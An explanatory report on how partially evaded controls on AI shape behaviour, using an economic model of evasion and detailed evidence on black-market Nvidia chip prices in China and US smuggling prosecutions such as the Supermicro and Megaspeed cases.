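# Partial controls on AI: how price, delay, monitoring, enforcement and permission shape behaviour

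## How a control that can be evaded still changes behaviour

A partial control is a rule or technical barrier that some actors evade but that still affects others, or affects the terms on which all of them act. Most controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are partial. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring some in anyway. AI companies turn away customers in certain countries, but resellers pass the service on to them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around the refusals. Each case shows that somebody found evasion worth the trouble, but nobody can call the control a failure without also knowing how much trouble it was and how many others decided against it.

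AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations at once; the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips and need more to run it for users. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs American export controls. It decides which goods and technologies need an export licence (government permission for a particular export), and it can attach conditions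 to a licence, refuse it or withdraw it.

Chips, weights and API access differ greatly in how a regulator can control them. Customs officers can seize chips because they are physical objects. Weights are files, and once a developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies. API access depends on the developer continuing to provide it, so the developer can monitor customers and cut them off.

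### Why evasion alone proves little

Suppose that 1,000 firms would each buy one machine if the law allowed it, and that after a ban 50 of them still get one, at twice the old price. Reporters can find those 50 firms and write about them, but the 950 purchases that did not happen leave no record. Leakage, the quantity that reaches the forbidden buyers as a share of what they want, is 5 per cent. This low figure suggests that the ban worked, but the ban could still have failed if the 50 were the very firms it was aimed at, and demand could have collapsed for some other reason. Judging the ban therefore requires knowing which firms evaded it, not just how many, and estimating what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

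In the 1990s, lawyers debated whether states could govern online activity. The "regulation skeptics", as Goldsmith (1998) called them in *Against Cyberanarchy*, argued that states could not, partly because users could get around any national rule. A publisher banned in one country could move its servers to another and still serve the same readers. Goldsmith agreed that publishers could do this, at some cost, but denied that it settled the matter. A state that cannot reach a foreign publisher can still act against people and equipment at home. It can penalise readers, impose duties on the internet providers that carry the material, regulate the hardware and software that receive it, or pursue the card companies that handle payment. Each of these measures makes the forbidden transaction more expensive or more difficult. Regulation "need not be perfect in this sense to be effective", he wrote.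 He proposed judging a regulation by whether it makes an activity expensive or difficult enough to bring it under acceptable control, which he treated as an empirical question whose answer would vary from case to case.

Goldsmith quotes another law professor in support, Lessig (1996), who wrote in *The Zones of Cyberspace* that "a regulation need not be absolutely effective to be sufficiently effective." A rule can make people do less of something without making it impossible. A decade later, Lessig (2006) made the same point in *Code version 2.0*, noting that locks are useful although people can pick them, and that a thin wire fence is enough to direct cattle. The fence example fairly describes how most people treat a minor obstacle, but it doesn't cover people who are determined to get past one, and much of the disagreement over AI controls is about them.

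### Five channels

A partial control can change behaviour through price, delay, monitoring, enforcement risk and dependence on permission.

Raising the price is the simplest way for a control that can be evaded to change behaviour. A cigarette tax makes smoking more expensive for most smokers, even while some buy untaxed packets from abroad. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) lists the tax among four ways a government might cut smoking, alongside a ban, an advertising campaign and a limit on nicotine. An outright ban raises the price through the black market, where smugglers charge a premium. The premium deters buyers, but it also keeps smugglers in business as long as it covers their costs and risks.

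Delay changes the behaviour of people who could afford the price. When a supermarket locks its razor blades in a cabinet, shoppers have to find an assistant with a key. Some wait and others leave. The cabinet delays honest customers too, and it may barely slow a thief with a screwdriver.

Monitoring raises the detection rate, the share of violations that authorities or investigators discover. If a railway puts more ticket inspectors on its trains, a passenger without a ticket is more likely to be caught, even though the fare and the fine stay the same.

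Enforcement risk is the threat of punishment if caught. A city increases it by tripling its parking fine, even without hiring more wardens. Deterrence occurs when a driver parks somewhere else because the expected punishment outweighs the gain.

People most easily overlook the effect of depending on permission, because nothing visible happens. A bar owner could make a little money by serving a sixteen-year-old. She refuses, perhaps less because of the fine for that one sale than because the council renews her alcohol licence every year and she can't run the bar without it. A company that needs export licences next year or relies on a supplier's goodwill has the same kind of reason to comply.

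The channels also take effect at different times. Law mostly works by threatening punishment afterwards, as Lessig observes in *The Constitution of Code*, while a physical barrier or a piece of software constrains people at once, whether or not they fear a penalty. An evader therefore always pays the extra price and suffers the delay, but is punished and loses permission only if caught.

### A decision rule

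That difference in timing gives a simple rule. An actor evades a control if

g > m + w + p(F + R)

where g is the gain from evasion over the best legal alternative, m the extra price, w the cost of the delay, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, and R the value of the future permissions that the actor would lose. All of them except p are sums of money. To see where the rule comes from, take the two possible outcomes. An evader who escapes detection ends up with g − m − w. One whom the authorities catch ends up with g − m − w − F − R. Weighting the outcomes by 1 − p and p gives an average of g − m − w − p(F + R), and evasion pays when that is above zero.

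The punishment part of the rule goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His 1968 article "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" assumed that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Becker also asked how much enforcement a society should want, since catching offenders costs money. His answer generally leaves some offences undeterred, so an economist in this tradition expects a well-designed rule to have some violators. Becker's model has a single term for punishment, but separating R from F is useful for AI controls because many of the firms involved depend on licences and supply contracts, and losing those may harm them far more than a fine.

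The gain g depends on the legal alternative as much as on the forbidden good, so a control of a given strictness works better when there is a tolerable substitute. Recorded music is an example. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a review of a book by Goldsmith and Tim Wu, retells their account of how record companies sued the filesharing services Napster and Grokster and then thousands of individual users. The suits against users raised p and F. Apple's iTunes then lowered g by giving listeners a lawful way to download songs, and it became about as successful as the filesharing networks. Kerr adds that use of those networks still remained very high.

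Suppose the extra price is 15, the cost of delay is 5, the chance of detection is 0.1 and the penalty is 100. A shell company has no licences or reputation to lose, so R = 0 and evasion costs it 15 + 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 30. An established distributor stands to lose permissions worth 300, so evasion costs it 15 + 5 + 0.1 × (100 + 300) = 60. Evasion is worthwhile for neither firm if the deal brings a gain of 10, for only the shell company if the gain is 40, and for both if it is 200.

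Changing one number at a time shows what each channel does to the cost of evasion.

| Change | Shell company (R = 0) | Distributor (R = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 60 |
| Extra price rises from 15 to 25 | 40 | 70 |
| Penalty rises from 100 to 200 | 40 | 70 |
| Chance of detection rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of detection falls to zero | 20 | 20 |

Each of the three increases adds 10 for the shell company, so it makes no difference which one the government chooses. For the distributor, better detection adds 40, while a higher price or a higher fine adds 10, because the chance of detection multiplies everything the distributor has at stake. In the last row there is no chance of detection, so penalties and licences add nothing to the total, however large they are, and the distributor behaves like the shell company.

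When the gain is 200, the authorities would have to raise the chance of detection to 0.45 to stop the distributor through monitoring alone, which is hard but imaginable. No amount of monitoring would stop the shell company, because even certain detection would bring its cost only to 120. Its owner would take the deal, pay the fine and start another company. To stop a company like that, a government has to raise the price, lengthen the delay, increase the penalty or seize the goods.

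The rule makes four simplifying assumptions. The first is that the evader keeps the gain after detection. If officials confiscate the goods and the whole gain with them, the thresholds in the example rise from 30 to about 33 and from 60 to about 67. The second is that evasion is a single act. Someone who ships ten times, with a 0.1 chance of detection each time, has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and a firm can lose its licence over one shipment. The third is that evaders know the true value of p, when in fact they act on what they believe it to be. Even if the true rate stays the same, a publicised arrest can raise their estimate and a long run of easy successes can lower it. The fourth is that people care only about averages, whereas a cautious company may avoid a gamble that is worth taking on average.

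### Sorting the casual from the determined

Despite these complications, a partial control still stops actors who have little to gain or a lot to lose by evading it, but not those who have a lot to gain or nothing to lose. It may therefore miss determined actors.

American export controls on encryption software in the 1990s sorted people in this way. Lessig agrees with the programmers who called the rules silly that anyone with technical skill could get encryption online, from any number of places. But he says companies like Netscape and IBM would not build and sell products that broke American regulations, because the government had a powerful threat against them. The rules therefore substantially held back the software that would have brought encryption to ordinary users. For a programmer at home, m, w and R were all close to zero, while for IBM R was enormous.

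The political scientist Margaret Roberts found something similar in Chinese internet censorship. Her book *Censored* (2018) distinguishes fear (the threat of punishment), friction (making information slower or harder to reach) and flooding (crowding it out with other material). Chinese readers can get round the national firewall with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country, but this takes a little money and effort, and most people do not bother. The state keeps its threats largely for people such as journalists and activists. On her account, the gaps in the system are compatible with its purpose, because a visible crackdown on everyone would draw attention to what the state wants the public to ignore.

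Kerr, writing eleven years earlier, had expected the opposite. He thought that censorship on the Chinese model needed high compliance and could not achieve its goals if millions of people got round it. The two disagree mainly about what the censor wants. A leaky firewall fails if the aim is to stop every citizen from reading a given report, but the leaks hardly matter if the aim is that most citizens never come across it. Roberts had a decade more evidence, and hers looks like the better reading of censorship. Her result does not carry over to every control, though, because a government worried about a weapon cannot ignore a determined minority the way a censor can.

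### Does the control reach the people who matter?

The main objection to partial controls is that they may stop people who have little to gain and much to lose, and who were never dangerous, while the dangerous carry on as before. Kerr argues that businesses are easier to regulate than individuals, because officials can find them and they have assets to lose, and that the general public is easier to regulate than a few committed wrongdoers. A modest measure may bring the public into line but only prompt the committed to work out a countermeasure. His example of an imperfect control is software that estimates the location of a website's visitors. At its best it identified the country with 99 per cent accuracy, but a determined user could defeat it fairly easily.

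He also thought that Goldsmith and Wu had picked favourable cases, and he listed nine in which the law had done badly. Attacks on computers were constant, yet federal prosecutors charged only about a hundred people a year with hacking. About two thirds of all email was spam. Every American state banned internet gambling, but millions of Americans still gambled about 6 billion dollars a year online. The sender of the "Love Bug" virus of 2000, which did billions of dollars' worth of damage, never faced charges, because his country, the Philippines, had no computer crime law under which it could extradite him. Detection did not help in that case. Goldsmith had conceded that a state can normally enforce its laws only against people who are present or own assets in its territory, or against whom another state will cooperate. For everyone else, the penalty F may be zero even when detection is certain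 (p = 1).

Goldsmith's one piece of evidence that controls affect behaviour is that companies and campaigners lobbied hard against proposed rules on gambling, encryption and digital goods. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because lobbying shows only that the rules would burden someone. The people who lobby tend to be those who intend to comply, so we would expect heavy lobbying even if the rules did not stop anyone willing to evade them.

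The design of a control partly determines who bears its burden. Lessig wrote that Congress's second statute to keep online pornography from children "burdened the wrong class of users", meaning adults. He proposed instead a browser setting for children that would signal websites to block the visitor, so adults would have had to do nothing. A badly aimed rule also encourages over-compliance, in which people give up more than the rule requires because the exact line is hard or risky to follow. That burden also falls on the law-abiding.

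How much evasion matters depends on how the harm comes about. Kerr points out that copyright law needs only modest compliance, because publishers and record companies only have to sell enough to make new work worth producing. Controls on chips can also hold a developer back despite some evasion, because a developer who obtains half the chips it wanted gets half the computing power they would have provided. Evasion matters far more for model weights, because a single stolen or published copy is enough to cause the harm. A control that stopped 99 out of 100 thieves would achieve very little once the remaining thief put the file online.

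Confirming the objection in a given case requires evidence about the dangerous actors in particular. Suppose a government bans sales of a chip to keep it from a few military laboratories. The objection holds if those laboratories still get about as many chips as they would have bought without the ban, at about the ordinary price and without much waiting, while universities and hospitals go without. It also holds if the laboratories switch to a substitute that serves them just as well, which is called displacement. It fails if they pay three times the price, wait a year or get only half as many chips. Counts of seizures and prosecutions don't settle the question, because they mostly reflect how hard the authorities looked. The number of firms that have stopped selling doesn't settle it either. Because the laboratories will hide their purchases, investigators usually have to rely on indirect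 signs, such as black-market prices, delivery times and the substitutes that buyers settle for.

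## What banned AI chips cost in China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to China, and in October 2023 it tightened the limits and applied them to more chips. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and sold it in China until April 2025, when Commerce began requiring a licence for that too. Washington eased its rule on the stronger H200 in 2026. It still bans exports of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). The black market deals mainly in the A100 (launched in 2020), the later H100 and H200, and two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300.

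Shipping a banned chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen breaks American law, but the Shenzhen dealer who resells it and the customer who buys it break no Chinese law. Most Chinese buyers therefore run little risk of punishment, so p and F in the decision rule are close to zero for them. American enforcement affects them mainly by raising the price they pay.

### Brokers and deal sizes

Dealers in China make little effort to hide their sales of banned AI chips. According to The Japan Times (2023), Reuters reporters visited SEG Plaza, an electronics mall in Shenzhen, in June 2023. Two vendors there offered small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security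 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Sellers who stated their stock claimed about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS calls these figures patchy and probably unreliable, and two brokers may well have advertised the same goods.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, collects the known deals, which range from a college student with six A100s to brokers with thousands of chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

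Epoch also describes three sales in which the chips resold for close to $50,000 each. One dealer sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, or about $51,500 each, and another sold 4,800 for $230 million, or about $48,000 each. A third broker, who called himself William, arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The first dealer's premium over the manufacturer's price was 106 per cent and the second's was only 28 per cent, because the manufacturer's price was about $50 million for the first batch, or $25,000 a chip, and $180 million for the second, or $37,500 a chip. Epoch's rule of thumb is that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but any such multiple depends heavily on what the manufacturer charges.

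Margins like these attract sellers. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, at a time when BIS's annual enforcement budget was about $55 million.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the H20 rule. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company documents and people directly involved in the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Nvidia told the newspaper it had no evidence of diversion. The most popular product, a rack of eight B200s, sold for 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* put this at about 50 per cent above the American price, with a margin of more than $100,000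 for the seller. One company, Gate of the Era, had sales of almost $400 million.

The B300 reached customers that autumn, and its price in China has since risen more than fivefold. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026, according to Reuters sources cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By June the price had passed 8 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that *Washington Post* journalists visiting Shenzhen in November were quoted up to $3.4 million. At the start of December the price was about 22 million yuan, according to resellers interviewed by the *South China Morning Post*, whose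 report is relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

| Date | Eight-chip B300 server in China | American price for comparison | Premium | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | about 15% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | about 80% | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | just under $400,000 | about 175% | Tom's Hardware |
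| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400% to 580% | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 150% to 290% | Freedom Bunker |

The Chinese price hardly changed between the last two rows. The premium appears to halve because the reporters used different American prices. The yuan column is a better guide to the trend, but it consists of quotes from a handful of sellers rather than records of sales. Some quotes may be fictitious. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports a warning from people in the trade that many online sellers are middlemen or scammers.

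The price of an A100 server also rose, from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June 2026, when the chip was about six years old. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026.

Washington's approval of H200 sales did not bring prices down, because Chinese customs officers held the chips at the border. Some buyers then turned to the black market for the H200s they had expected to buy legally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. In early 2026, one reseller wanted about 2.3 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly 50 per cent above the official Chinese list price. By contrast, news that Washington would license the H20 again was enough to quieten the black market in July 2025, because buyers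 expected a legal substitute and so had less to gain from evasion.

### What a smuggler has to charge

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for C and spends k on handling it, including freight, false papers and a front company. With probability q, officials seize the server before the sale. The smuggler then loses C + k and pays a penalty F. Otherwise the server sells at a price S, for a profit of S − C − k. The average profit is

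(1 − q)(S − C − k) − q(C + k + F) = (1 − q)S − C − k − qF

A risk-neutral seller is one who cares only about the average. Such a seller breaks even when this expression equals zero, which gives

S = (C + k + qF)/(1 − q)

Let C = 100, k = 10 and F = 50. If officials never seize anything, the smuggler has to charge 110 to break even. The break-even price rises to 115/0.9, or about 128, at q = 0.1 and to 122.5/0.75, or about 163, at q = 0.25. If officials seized half of all shipments, it would be 270.

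Most of the increase comes from lost cargo. At q = 0.25, the seller has to recover the cost of four servers by selling three, which would push the price to about 147 even with no penalty. The penalty adds only another 17. It would add more for someone American prosecutors can reach, since an export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Epoch points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. If investigators find out only after the sale, the smuggler has already been paid and loses just F. The break-even price is then C + k + qF, which is 122.5 at q = 0.25 instead of 163. Late detection therefore raises the price much less than a seizure at the port does, unless the court also takes the proceeds or the sentence is severe.

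The extra price m in the buyer's decision rule is the difference between S and the legal price. A threat to smugglers outside China therefore raises the price that buyers in China pay.

### Why a high premium does not prove strong enforcement

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and work out the chance of seizure from the price:

q = (S − C − k)/(S + F)

With the same k and F, the 50 per cent premium of July 2025 gives q = 0.2. A premium of 400 per cent, the low end of the range for late November 2026, gives about 0.7. Officials are unlikely to have been seizing seven servers in ten when Shenzhen traders could still get a quote by phoning their suppliers. One trader also claimed that people in the business were making about $15 million a month, which is unlikely if they were selling at a break-even price.

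The formula gives the price at which smugglers break even on average. Competition pushes the market price down towards that level only when new smugglers can enter the trade and find servers to buy. Otherwise, the price rises to what the most eager buyers will pay, and sellers with stock keep the difference. Cautious sellers would also want more than the break-even price, so the premium could overstate q even without scarcity.

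Demand for computing power in China grew rapidly in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax and Zhipu reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December and the following February and March, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard. A memory shortage made all AI hardware more expensive. Beijing's block on the H200, which was unrelated to American enforcement, sent buyers back to the black market.

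An American rule can also raise the price without making smuggling any harder. In mid-November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese AI companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and some of those companies presumably then tried to get the same chips at home. This displacement raises the black-market price even if customs officers catch no more shipments. Freedom Bunker blames the rule for making smuggling more expensive, but most of the rise came before the rule, although traders may have seen it coming. A Shenzhen trader told the *Washington Post* that a B300 server had cost $2 million two months before the newspaper's visit, according to The Insider's *WP*, a summary in Russian. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price at $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the rule.

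Outside China, the rule pushed prices down. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia began to sell chips that they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s came up for sale. The American rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 at the end of November. Cheaper chips abroad reduce C and therefore the smuggler's break-even price. If the Chinese price stays at $3 million, the smuggler earns more from each successful delivery.

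Quantities would help to separate these causes. If the price rises and fewer chips arrive, supply has shrunk, whereas a higher price with more arrivals points to growing demand. The *Financial Times* investigation gives both a price and a rough quantity. Epoch estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, with the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. The H20s that China imported legally from the chip's introduction in 2024 until the ban had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Smugglers brought in about a fifth as much in three months, at only about 50 per cent above American prices. Supply responded easily to extra demand, and the control was doing little to limit supply.

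However, that supply may have depended on only a few people. Gate of the Era alone accounted for about two-fifths of the reported sales. American prosecutors later alleged that $510 million worth of one manufacturer's servers had reached China in April and May 2025, although Epoch could not tell how much of this was already in the newspaper's total. A trade with a few large suppliers can grow fast, but it can also shrink after a few arrests. Reuters sources linked the spring 2026 shortage to the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, the American server maker. Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia then closed more routes.

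There is no comparable count of chips for late 2026, only signs of scarcity. Two resellers described waits of several weeks or longer, and a third said that B300 servers had long been out of stock, to buy or to rent. A trader complained to the *Washington Post* that demand would disappear if prices went much higher. Together with the price, these reports suggest that supply had tightened, and not only that demand had grown. They do not show how much of the $3 million was due to enforcement.

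Rental prices show what computing power costs after it has reached China. In 2024 a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour there and $10 in the United States, according to *Financial Times* figures in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. A year earlier the Shenzhen vendors had been asking double the usual price for the same chip. Small buyers can evidently pay a premium at market stalls even when data centres have plenty of computing power. By June 2026 Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. That change is better evidence of tight supply than the price of any one server.

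### Costs that the price leaves out

Nvidia offers no service, support or repairs for restricted products in China. It has called building data centres from smuggled chips a "losing proposition", though it has an obvious interest in playing down the trade. Chinese dealers have partly filled the gap. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* describes vendors who advertised their own testing and after-sales support in 2025. But they can't provide Nvidia's warranty, and a buyer has to trust that the dealer will still be in business when something breaks.

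Poor support can add as much to the cost of a smuggled server as the price premium does. Suppose a legal server costs 100 and lasts four years, while a smuggled one costs 150 and lasts three because nobody can get the right parts. The legal server costs 25 a year and the smuggled one 50, so a premium of 50 per cent at purchase becomes 100 per cent per year of use.

Buyers also risk paying for chips that never arrive. Some Shenzhen traders keep their chips in warehouses in the city and in Hong Kong, and show them only to customers who have paid in advance. The price does not reflect the risk of paying a stranger $3 million and waiting weeks for delivery, especially in a market with many scammers.

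Buying chips in small lots is especially inconvenient for anyone training a large model. A company that wanted 10,000 chips and could get 300 at a time would have to place 34 orders, and might end up with a mixture of H100s, H200s and B300s in servers from several makers. During training, the chips share one calculation and keep exchanging results, so a slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Engineers can divide the work to suit a mixed cluster, but this takes time and wastes some capacity. Mixed lots are much less of a problem for running finished models, since each server can answer its own requests.

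A single large order avoids these difficulties but is easier to notice. William's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Large machines still get through. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg found loan documents for a GB300 NVL72 in a Shanghai data centre. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such racks were too big to smuggle.

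### Who can still afford them

High prices most affect buyers who need many chips. With 100 million yuan, a company could have bought 25 B300 servers, or 200 chips, in late 2025. The same money bought 14 servers in April 2026 and only four, or 32 chips, in early December. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have lost more than four-fifths of the computing power it could buy, even though it could still find a seller.

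Many buyers settled for alternatives. In April, some companies that could no longer afford a B300 server looked into renting one for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, three years' rent would roughly equal the purchase price. Others bought A100s or modified gaming cards to run AI models. The largest technology companies can afford the hardware, but many avoid owning Nvidia products directly because they fear American sanctions. For them, R, the value of the permissions and business they could lose, outweighs the premium.

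Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent a comparable server continuously for about six years at American rates, which is probably longer than the chips will be useful. The same resellers still offered H200s, H100s and A100s, so the article goes too far in concluding that nobody would pay so much unless the alternative was no computing power at all. The remaining buyers more likely value the B300 far above these older chips, or expect Chinese rents to stay well above American ones.

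Chinese public institutions have continued to make small purchases of restricted chips throughout the controls. In tender documents from November 2023 to February 2024, Reuters found ten organisations that had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips from 11 little-known retailers, according to Kathimerini's *Η Κίνα απέκτησε πρόσβαση σε προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia*. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state aviation research centre and a space science centre, and each tender was worth $10,000 to $259,000. Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions, so some may have been old stock. Old stock is a less likely explanation for later purchases. GZERO Media, citing public records, reports that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted chips in November 2026.

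Buyers with access to credit can spend more. The company that obtained the 72-chip rack in Shanghai used it as security for a 96 million yuan bank loan. Another company at the same site had borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency, and its loan application described a Blackwell server.

How much a high price deters buyers depends on how many chips they need and how much money they can raise. It is useful against a developer who wants tens of thousands of chips to train a model, but far less so against a military laboratory that needs two or three servers. Even at $3 million each, those servers may be a small part of the cost of a weapons programme.

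## Catching chip smugglers: inspections, location checks and prosecutions

The United States can do little to enforce its laws against a chip buyer in Shenzhen, but it can enforce them against many of the people and companies that supply the chips, including exporters in Texas, employees of server makers, and firms in Singapore or Thailand that want to keep buying American goods. In 2025 and 2026, prosecutors brought several large cases against alleged smugglers, some of whom had traded for years before anyone stopped them.

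### Relabelled chips and dummy servers

Alan Hao Hsu's conviction was the first for diverting AI chips, according to the US attorney in Houston. Prosecutors called the case Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), prosecutors said he bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and disguised them on shipping documents as adapters and computer servers. Hao Global had virtually no assets, so more than $50 million in funding came from companies and individuals with ties to China. Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025, and the US attorney said they had kept about $100 million more in chips from going overseas.

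*DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, from Real America's Voice, reports that Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 and describes the charges against two other men. People working for Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on chips in American warehouses with the name of an invented company, Sandkyan. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

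In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case, accusing three men of conspiring to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and director of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. A company in South-East Asia allegedly ordered the servers and posed as their final user. According to the allegations, Supermicro assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China (iTnews, *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*). The South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors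 say that about $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

To hide the missing servers, the conspirators allegedly set up thousands of non-working dummies. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies, and that surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The dummies were meant to deceive Supermicro's compliance team and a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the stored servers in December 2025, months after the real ones had allegedly left for China.

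Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the charges against them remain allegations. Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. It had still profited from the orders. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) estimates that the alleged front company supplied about 5% of what Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025, and a sales department has little reason to question such a large customer.

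Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that federal agents arrested Greg Lui in October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers with $300 million worth of AI chips to China. The government counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today. The government also claims an 18-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden years, but doesn't give the amounts. Neither figure measures the share of smugglers caught, because nobody knows how many the investigators missed.

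### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia within about two years of its founding. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. American authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

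The Commerce and Justice departments published their own chronology in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

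Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, when it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) notes that officials will presume against granting one. The seven include Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to a source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity. Alibaba called the listing an error and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

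Officials could have acted sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the listing for months and the decision lay with Commerce, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Commerce has not explained the delay. Investigators sometimes avoid public action so as not to warn a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since they interviewed its chief executive.

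Nvidia's private ban came much sooner than the official one and shows that a buyer can lose permission without any finding of guilt. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary in The Legal 500, advises companies that a supplier can cut them off without official notice. But a private ban binds only the company that imposes it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that Megaspeed went on buying chips after June 2025, and he asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, which is consistent with his claim but doesn't confirm it, since much or all of the hardware could have arrived before the ban.

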